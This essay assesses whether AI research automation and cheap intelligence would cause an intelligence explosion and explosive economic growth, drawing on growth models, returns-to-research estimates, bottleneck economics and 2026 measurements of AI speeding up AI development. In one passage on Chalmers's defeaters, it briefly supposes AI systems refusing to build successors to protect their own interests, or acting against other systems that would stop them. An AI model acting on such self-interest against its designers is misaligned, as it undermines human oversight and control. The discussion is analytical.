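Economic output should be a better guide than population to how much a society can invent. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Its core is

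growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is gross world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes 3.5 times as large.

Any B above zero gives a finite date. By Ord's method, the time left is the sum of dy/(s × y^(1+B)) from today's output to infinity, which comes to

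time left = 1 / (B × s × yᴮ) = 1 / (B × current growth rate).

At 3% growth, the curve reaches infinity in 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55 and 333 years if B is 0.1. The doomsday forecast for population, where B is about 1, failed because growth slowed. In 1968, population was growing at 2.1% a year by Roodman's figures, which put infinity about 48 years away, in 2016. At growth of about 1% a year, it is roughly a century away.

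Roodman added random shocks to his equation to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, hoping this would make infinite growth possible instead of certain. It remained almost certain. Starting from 2019, his fitted model gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that growth never explodes and a median explosion date of 2047, give or take 16 years.

The time-left formula shows why 2047 is so early. With B at 0.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6% a year, and at that rate the formula would put infinity 50 years away. The model calculates growth from the size of the economy alone, so it doesn't account for the decades in which growth was slower than its curve implies.

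Roodman made a similar check. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and simulated what came next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and output since 1990 has been unusually low compared with them.

Roodman also gets explosive growth from a simple model of an economy, so the explosion is not just a result of his choice of curve. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If investment then adds 4 units to each input, they rise to 6 and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. In the next generation, each input rises to 42 and output to 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output grows by a larger factor each generation, first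 4, then 9, then 49.

The standard growth models of economics avoid infinite output in finite time by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model. Robert Solow, who built the best known of them, joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound, and another to say it will do so "before Christmas". Roodman thinks his own assumption is more realistic, because richer societies do spend more on research. But the infinity is unreal even in his toy economy, because each generation takes time and output after ten generations is enormous but finite. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

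### One curve or several jumps

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, has two main objections to reading economic history as one accelerating curve. The first is that the ancient data are poor. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a guess at what people need to survive. Most of the early output series is likewise based on guesses about population. Von Foerster's formula puts about 95 million people in the world at the time of Christ, while Yakovenko's early curve gives about 190 million. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15%.

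Garfinkel also objects that a few separate jumps may explain the record as well as a smooth curve does. He thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Farmers could build up land, animals and tools, which mobile foragers could not, and industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research. His regression on population up to 1700 gave a range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent B, so the data did not rule out plain exponential growth before industry.

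Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, but that the important question is whether B is above zero. He also complained that critics who say several jumps fit "as well" rarely define a good fit. Any curve fits any data if the error term is large enough. But he agreed that growth may have come in jumps, and his own results for the 19th century suggest this.

Some acceleration in population growth before 1700 is hard to deny. On Yakovenko's curve, population grew about 52-fold in the 10,000 years before Christ and about threefold in the 1,700 years after. If it had grown at the later rate during the early period, it would have increased more than 700-fold. Even bad estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much. But the estimates are too crude to show whether growth sped up gradually or jumped as farming spread through each region. Radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists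 use to track population, suggest separate jumps in several places.

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson worked out the version in which growth jumps, modelling the economy as a series of exponential growth modes. In one of his fits, output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era, while the industrial mode was approaching a doubling every 6.3 years. Each new mode was roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the last. If another mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

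The forecast of very rapid growth therefore doesn't depend on the hyperbola. Hanson concluded that, going by the data alone, we should expect very large changes within a century. Roodman added that if the pattern continued, another jump would follow within days and cut the doubling time to seconds, which is again a singularity. But the pattern consists of two jumps, which aren't enough to show that there will be a third. The world economy took 19 years to double after 2000, about three times as long as Hanson's industrial mode would take.

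Economists who look at shorter periods reach a different conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares Hanson's result with that of William Nordhaus, who checked recent economic data for signs of a coming explosion and concluded that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away. Recent data come from a world where people do the research and families are small, unlike the long series, which reflects a time when extra food led to population growth. Which is the better guide depends on whether anything restores that feedback loop.

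### Kurzweil's milestones

Ray Kurzweil's case for acceleration goes back much further, to before humans existed. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted the time between successive major events in the history of life and technology against how long ago they happened. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few years. He took this as evidence for his law of accelerating returns and dated the singularity to 2045.

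One of his charts used a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reprints the list, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, and fits a curve to it:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The curve fits almost perfectly. It is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029, although Kurzweil called the trend exponential. Korotayev thinks Kurzweil missed this. But Ord notes that Kurzweil had considered hyperbolic growth in a 2003 debate and rejected it in favour of N log N growth, because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

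The list groups and dates events very loosely. One milestone combines the invention of zero and decimals, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, and dates them all to about 560, which is wrong for each of them. Another puts the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago, about 11 million years too late. A third gives a single date, 430 million years ago, to everything from the Cambrian explosion to the first reptiles, which were more than 200 million years apart. The choice of which events to merge, and which of their dates to use, strongly affects the spacing between milestones.

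A deeper problem is that people remember the recent past better than the distant past. On average, each event on Modis's list is a little less than half as old as the one before it. A list with that spacing always gives a curve that runs to infinity just after the list ends. A scholar in 1500 who knew much more about the previous century than about earlier times could have drawn up such a list, and it would have put the singularity in the 16th century. Korotayev answers that Alexander Panov in Moscow made a similar list at about the same time from different sources, without knowing of Modis's, and got much the same curve. Panov's result shows that Modis did not invent the pattern, but both men were looking back from the same year with the same sort of records.

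Modis himself has become a critic of the singularity. He argues that growth in nature follows S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off. In 2021 he also objected that the trend implied about five new milestones in the previous 20 years, each as important as the transistor or the structure of DNA, but he could not find one. Korotayev's version of the formula implies fewer over that period. Starting from 2000, it predicts milestones in about 2014, 2021 and 2025, and infinitely many by 2029. Someone could propose deep learning as the first and mRNA vaccines as the second, but nobody has a rule for deciding whether they count.

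Kurzweil's more specific forecasts are easier to check. In 2009 he predicted that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that this doesn't seem to have happened.

### What a fitted curve can show

The long record does show that growth has sped up enormously, whichever curve fits it best. Yakovenko calculates that if population had kept growing at its pace before 3000 BCE, there would be about 200 million people today, around a fortieth of the real number.

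The date of an infinity is much less certain, because small changes in the data or method move it by decades. Estimates of the exponent in von Foerster's formula range from 0.7 to 1, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). *Hominid evolution* (2010) still reported no clear departure from the hyperbola and put the infinity at about 2040. Its curve gives 14 billion people for 2023, but the actual population was 8 billion. A curve can fit all the data up to the present but fail soon afterwards, because the data don't reflect later changes.

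The probabilities have the same weakness. Roodman's 1 in 10⁶⁹ is the chance that growth never explodes if his model is right and stays right, and he says it leaves out any doubt about the model's structure. If there is even a 10% chance that the structure is wrong, the chance of no explosion could be as high as 10%. Rodriguez's estimate of recovery after a collapse has this problem too.

Roodman's simulations are less encouraging for a society that starts again than the headline result suggests. Each began with the world of 10,000 BCE. The median run exploded in 1527, but among the 20 he plotted, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. Even though the model all but guarantees an explosion and has a whole world of people to do the inventing, chance alone moves the date by thousands of years. In Kremer's model, a small band of survivors would also start very slowly, because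 so few people would be having ideas.

Kremer's mechanism is more useful than any of the dates because it gives the conditions for growth to keep speeding up. Extra output has to produce extra researchers, and those researchers have to produce enough new ideas to raise output again. The first condition held for most of history and failed in the 20th century. AI might restore it, but the curves can't show when, because people did the inventing in all the centuries they cover.

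## Whether AI that improves AI leads to an intelligence explosion

The feedback loop behind population growth broke when extra income stopped producing extra inventors. The fifth step of the thesis is that AI systems will become good enough at AI research to design their own successors. This could restart the loop, because a richer company could buy more chips to run more AI researchers, and every improvement to the software would make those researchers better.

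I. J. Good made the argument in a 1965 passage that Chalmers quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

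Chalmers argues that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design something more intelligent than anything people could have designed. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how large each improvement will be. If each one is half the size of the last, the machines can go on improving for ever without their total gain exceeding twice the first improvement.

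### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises. The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as the average human. The second is that if they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow. The third is that such AI will lead to superintelligence. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the later ones, a much more cautious timeline than Good's.

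Chalmers also has a second argument for human-level AI, besides the one from evolution. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a system that behaves like an intelligent person is intelligent by his definition. Someone could still reply that some part of human thinking isn't mechanical. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. AI systems now settle open problems in mathematics, so the premise that there will be human-level AI looks much stronger than it did then.

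Getting beyond human-level intelligence requires a method that people can extend. Chalmers notes that having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't produce greater intelligence. Simulating a brain more accurately also stops helping once the simulation works as well as the original. Machine learning can be extended, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so there is little reason to expect it to stop exactly at the human level.

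The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first system is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If every generation adds another 10%, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

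These percentages depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps its logarithm, on which it fails. He suggests measuring a particular ability instead, such as programming. The argument then works only if better programmers are proportionately better at building programmers, and if improving programming ability also improves other abilities, such as skill in science. He thinks it will improve enough of them to be interesting, but regards this as an open question.

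He offers very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He points out that Alan Turing's abilities differed relatively little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both points seem right. The example also doesn't show whether Turing's machines could design better machines, which is the step that matters.

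Chalmers also allows for defeaters, which he defines as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Besides the disasters, disinclination and active prevention already mentioned, he considers shortages of energy or money, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI. Machines might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that a successor would threaten their interests. A single system that strongly wanted to create successors might overcome this, but only if it came first, since other systems could otherwise stop it. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely defeaters, so even he does not consider the explosion inevitable.

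### Whether growth could last long enough

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He objects to how fast, and for how long, it would then have to grow to produce an intelligence explosion. Some supporters of the idea set a minimum target of 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, so an explosion lasting months would need far faster growth that never slowed.

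The best-known argument for such growth is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom models the rate at which an AI system improves as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He supposes that AI has been doubling in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that systems get easier to improve as they get better. Once the systems supply most of the effort themselves, capability in his model reaches infinity in 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since keeping chips on their historical trend took 18 times as much research. He also doubts that capability doubled at that rate, because better chips don't make a computer proportionately more intelligent.

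This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but a defender can claim much less than infinite growth. Five doublings would make AI systems 32 times as capable, and even if they then levelled off, the world would have changed a great deal. Chalmers similarly says that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it leaves out part of the thesis, because people might still be able to understand what comes after a burst of progress that ends after five doublings.

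Thorstad's objection about physical limits has the same weakness. Chips can take only so much power without overheating, the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. But as Chalmers argued, such limits may lie far above the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one AI chip can use several hundred, so there is probably a lot of room for improvement. The limits are a more convincing reason to expect delay, because even a very intelligent system would have to wait for new factories. Defenders therefore usually argue for an explosion in software alone, in which AI systems find better algorithms and run them on existing chips.

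Thorstad also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972.

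Part of this result comes from the scales used to measure progress. Chess Elo ratings are logarithmic: each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The scale doesn't explain the result for weather forecasts, where an extra day of useful forecasting is hard to get.

The defender can also avoid measuring intelligence by counting AI researchers instead. A company can run twice as many copies of its AI researcher, without making any of them cleverer, if it doubles its chips or halves the computing power its software needs. How much this speeds up research depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

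### The condition for acceleration

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest discoveries are made first, and the remaining ones are harder to make. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad says AI systems that do research may cope better with the growing amount a researcher has to learn, but this does not make the remaining discoveries easier.

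He is right that AI research gets harder, but an explosion can happen anyway if better AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Let S be the level of AI software and R the research effort that goes into it. A standard model is

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × R^a

or, dividing by S,

growth rate of S = R^a / S^b.

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, but a is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly progress gets harder. If b is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If b is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given effort produces. Bostrom's model sets b at 0, so it has no fishing-out.

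To keep growth steady, R^a has to rise in step with S^b, so each doubling of research effort buys a/b doublings of S. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Now suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much of it on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to S, and

growth rate of S ∝ S^(a−b).

This increases with S only when a is larger than b, that is, when r is greater than 1. Suppose b = 1 and the first doubling after AI takes over lasts one year.

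| | a = 1.2 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.23 times |
| Tenth doubling | about 3½ months | 6½ years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 30 years |

If a is 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, so the formula reaches infinity, though in practice growth would hit some limit first. If a is 0.7, the software never stops improving and is about a thousand times better after 30 years, but each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. A fairly small difference in r therefore determines whether an explosion happens.

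Under this condition, evidence that ideas are getting harder to find isn't enough by itself to rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled roughly 21 times while chip research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. So r was about 5, far above what an explosion needs, even though each researcher's productivity fell sharply. This doesn't mean chip progress will explode, because a better chip doesn't design its successor and factories take years to build.

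Estimates of r for software are much closer to 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated it at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every change and keep good records. Their estimates for some other kinds of software, such as image recognition, were above 1 but had a wide margin of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, for the moment when AI takes over AI research. They expected r to fall as software approached its limits. Their model gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

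The range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both futures in the table. The data are also hard to interpret because AI companies bought more chips while hiring more researchers. Counting only the researchers attributes to them progress that came partly from the chips, which makes the estimate of r too high.

The value of r matters for the inevitability claim because it probably depends more on the nature of the problem than on who is working on it. If r is above 1 for us, it should be above 1 for other civilisations that reach the same stage. Whether a restarted society would have an industrial revolution is a different question, because local prices and luck may have been decisive in ours. But an r above 1 matters only for a civilisation that already has AI researchers and enough chips to run them.

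### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Thorstad borrows another objection from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster but one-tenth can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. When the nine-tenths go s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s),

which is 5.3 for s = 10 and 9.2 for s = 100. A bottleneck of this kind rules out an infinite explosion. It doesn't rule out a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year, and people also reorganise their work to depend less on the slow part.

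Experiments are probably the slow part of AI research. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and this takes chips. If a company had 1,000 times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power.

The model above can include this. Suppose research effort, R, depends equally on labour and computing power, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI labour doubles and the chips stay the same, research effort rises by only 41%. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 2, because better software increases only labour, and labour's share is only half. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 for r, labour's share would have to be more than 83% for growth to accelerate. The same arithmetic applies while people still do part of the research.

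Those who doubt that chips are a serious constraint say AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from small models. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Those who think the constraint is serious reply that some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers need experiments near the size of the best current models, and that size keeps growing.

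In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff, wages and computing power from four leading AI companies to estimate whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for the shortage. When it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all computing power for research equally, but about zero when they measured it by how many experiments at the scale of the best models it could run. Their data therefore support either side, depending on whether progress requires experiments at that scale.

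Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If they had spent half their time on other work, and every project needed a fixed amount of both, even instant coding could not have more than doubled the code they produced. Either the other work was not such a strict limit, or much of the extra code was worth little. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued from the same figure that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, though he said that others at METR, a non-profit organisation, disagreed. One reply suggested that people might be testing more ideas but finding good ones only about as often as before.

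### Measuring the speed-up in 2026

METR, which tests AI models and studies how much they speed up research, had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

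METR was confident that the speed-up had not come from faster growth in training computation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, because they had put little effort into their answers and because individual employees' speed is not the same as the company's overall speed.

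The finding is strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. On the model above, doubling the growth rate takes about 1.8 times as much research effort if a is 1.2, and about 2.7 times if a is 0.7, even before accounting for progress getting harder. Useful AI assistants could have supplied either amount. Showing that the loop sustains itself would require the speed-up to keep growing after AI was doing nearly all the research, without matching growth in chips. That hasn't happened yet. People still direct the work at Anthropic, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

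METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for comparison, may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that two separate trends fit best on three of its four measures, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. A one-off change of method can therefore look much like a feedback loop. However, Anthropic had reasoning models well before October 2025, so the switch to them probably doesn't explain most of METR's result.

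METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Outsiders can't check this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

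In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes that, on a simple extrapolation from the report, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help, could be less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. But the extrapolation assumes that the speed-up from giving people better tools will continue when the tools work alone, which is disputed.

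Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, in this case in OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the loss has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki writes that the models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 40%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

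The loss fell steeply in 2026, but the slow progress before that makes the change look more dramatic. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but mostly through training after pretraining, and the loss doesn't measure those gains. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

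We also can't infer much about r from the record, because OpenAI doesn't say how much research went into each model. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Some evidence from real work is less impressive than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems can complete inside the company with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. He says this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted by the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid self-improvement. The forecast was so steep that progress on real tasks could fall behind it and still be accelerating.

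The most direct test is to have AI systems do the research. METR used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain takes people about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500. METR then let six AI models start from the March 2026 record and spend up to $10,000 each. Two older models made no gain distinguishable from random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By METR's estimate, people could have made those gains for about $2,500 and $3,750. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

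The contest tests whether AI can replace human researchers, while r describes what happens after it has. A low score therefore shows that the formula in which AI supplies all the research effort did not yet apply to those models, not that r is below 1. One contest is also a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a sudden surge of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics once the models were good enough. He argues that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. But he accepts that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and those experiments need chips.

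## Whether cheap intelligence would make output grow explosively

The sixth step of the thesis is that cheap intelligence will make the output of the whole economy grow explosively. This is a separate step because AI systems that design better AI systems don't produce wheat or houses by doing so. Researchers often call growth explosive when gross world product rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. In a decade, output rises by about a third at 3% a year and nearly fourteenfold at 30%.

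### When machines can do all the work

Each machine added to an economy normally raises output by less than the one before. Davidson (2021) gives the example of laptops in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another. An economy can turn its output into more laptops but not into more workers, so growth from this source fades.

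If machines could do everything that workers do, a richer economy could build more workers just as it builds more factories. This would restore the loop in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output further, but with AI workers in place of the people.

Some typical figures show how fast this could go. Suppose a country's machines and buildings are worth 2.5 years of its output, it invests 20% of its output, and 5% of the machines and buildings wear out each year. If machines do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of them, and

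growth = 0.20/2.5 − 0.05 = 3% a year.

So replacing every worker would not cause explosive growth if each machine produced no more for its cost than capital does today. But if better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11%. A second doubling raises it to 27% and a third to 59%. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that do the research as well as the other work, and it depends on the returns to that research.

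In a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson noted that income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up, but that growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. He doubted that the steady growth would last, because most models that explain it work only if some parameter has exactly the right value. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth would follow from it at more than a third, which together give a chance of more than 10%. Progress since 2021 mostly affects the first number. Even if we raised it to 90%, a one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow would give only 30% overall.

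Critics told him that 30% growth is far outside anything people have seen. He replied that the same was true of 0.3% growth in about 1400 and 3% growth shortly after 1900. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks growth rates can't change, though the rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500 years.

### The slowest task

The bottleneck argument that Thorstad used against fast AI research comes from work in 2017 by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and it applies to the whole economy too. Most products need many tasks that complement each other, so doing one of them better doesn't make up for doing another badly. A simple version is

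Y = 1 / (s/x + (1 − s)/z)

where Y is output, s is the share of tasks that machines have taken over, x is the productivity of those tasks and z is the productivity of the rest. Everything starts at 1. If machines take over half the tasks and become ten times as productive, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8. If they become infinitely productive, the first term vanishes and output is 1/(1 − s), which is only 2. With 90% of the tasks automated, the limit is 10, as it was for research.

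How low the limit is depends on how easily people can do without the slow tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If σ is the elasticity of substitution, infinitely productive machines multiply output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The simple version above uses σ = 0.5. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, think 0.3 is more realistic.

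| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so even infinitely productive programmers would raise output by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods is 0.5. Roughly a third of output pays for work that someone could do on a computer.

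These limits hold only if people who lose their tasks do nothing else. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, automating half the tasks would double the number of people on each of the others, and the limit at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4. At 90% it would rise from 10 to 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same formula for research, where the limit is the number of researchers divided by (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)). In practice, retraining a programmer as an electrician takes time, so the true limit lies between the lower and higher figures.

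The formula also produces Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has risen because they could have taken jobs in industries that became more productive. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and sectors where productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending.

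In the example with half the tasks automated, doubling machine productivity from 1 to 2 raises output by a third. When machines are ten times as productive, the automated tasks account for 9% of spending, and doubling machine productivity again raises output by less than 5%. Doubling it from 100 to 200 raises output by half a percent.

Measured output can therefore understate physical change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates GDP growth from growth in factories, buildings and manufactured goods, which could be very fast even if Baumol's effect slowed GDP growth. This matters for post-scarcity because someone who needs a house cares more about the number of houses than about GDP. People could also become rich without explosive growth. World output is roughly $14,000 per person, and a tenfold increase would raise it above current US output per person.

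### Whether machines can do the last tasks

Defenders of explosive growth reply that full automation removes the bottleneck. If s is 1, the formula becomes Y = x and there is no limit. Aghion and his co-authors accepted this, and Jones and Tonetti build it into their model. In that model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If people always have to do some small share of tasks, such as 3%, growth ends up at the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If the share that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, either outcome is possible.

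The speed of automation matters as well as its end point. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines are infinitely productive at whatever they can do, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. For automation alone to produce 30% growth, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink by 23% every year. After ten years, people would be doing only 7% of the tasks they started with. In a model described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), bottlenecks likewise don't rule out a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

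Jones and Tonetti estimated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and more capital don't explain.) This supports the idea of weak links, because improving machines at the tasks they already did would not have been enough to sustain that growth. But the minimum depends on σ, and falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. The estimate also relies on asking ChatGPT what share of tasks was automated in each period, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

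They then simulated future growth under two assumptions. If machines keep improving at the pace of American business as a whole, growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A simpler formula that omits the full effect of weak links puts the explosion around 2043. The fast simulation already no longer fits the economy as a whole, because it starts at 4.2% growth in 2020 and implies about 5% by now.

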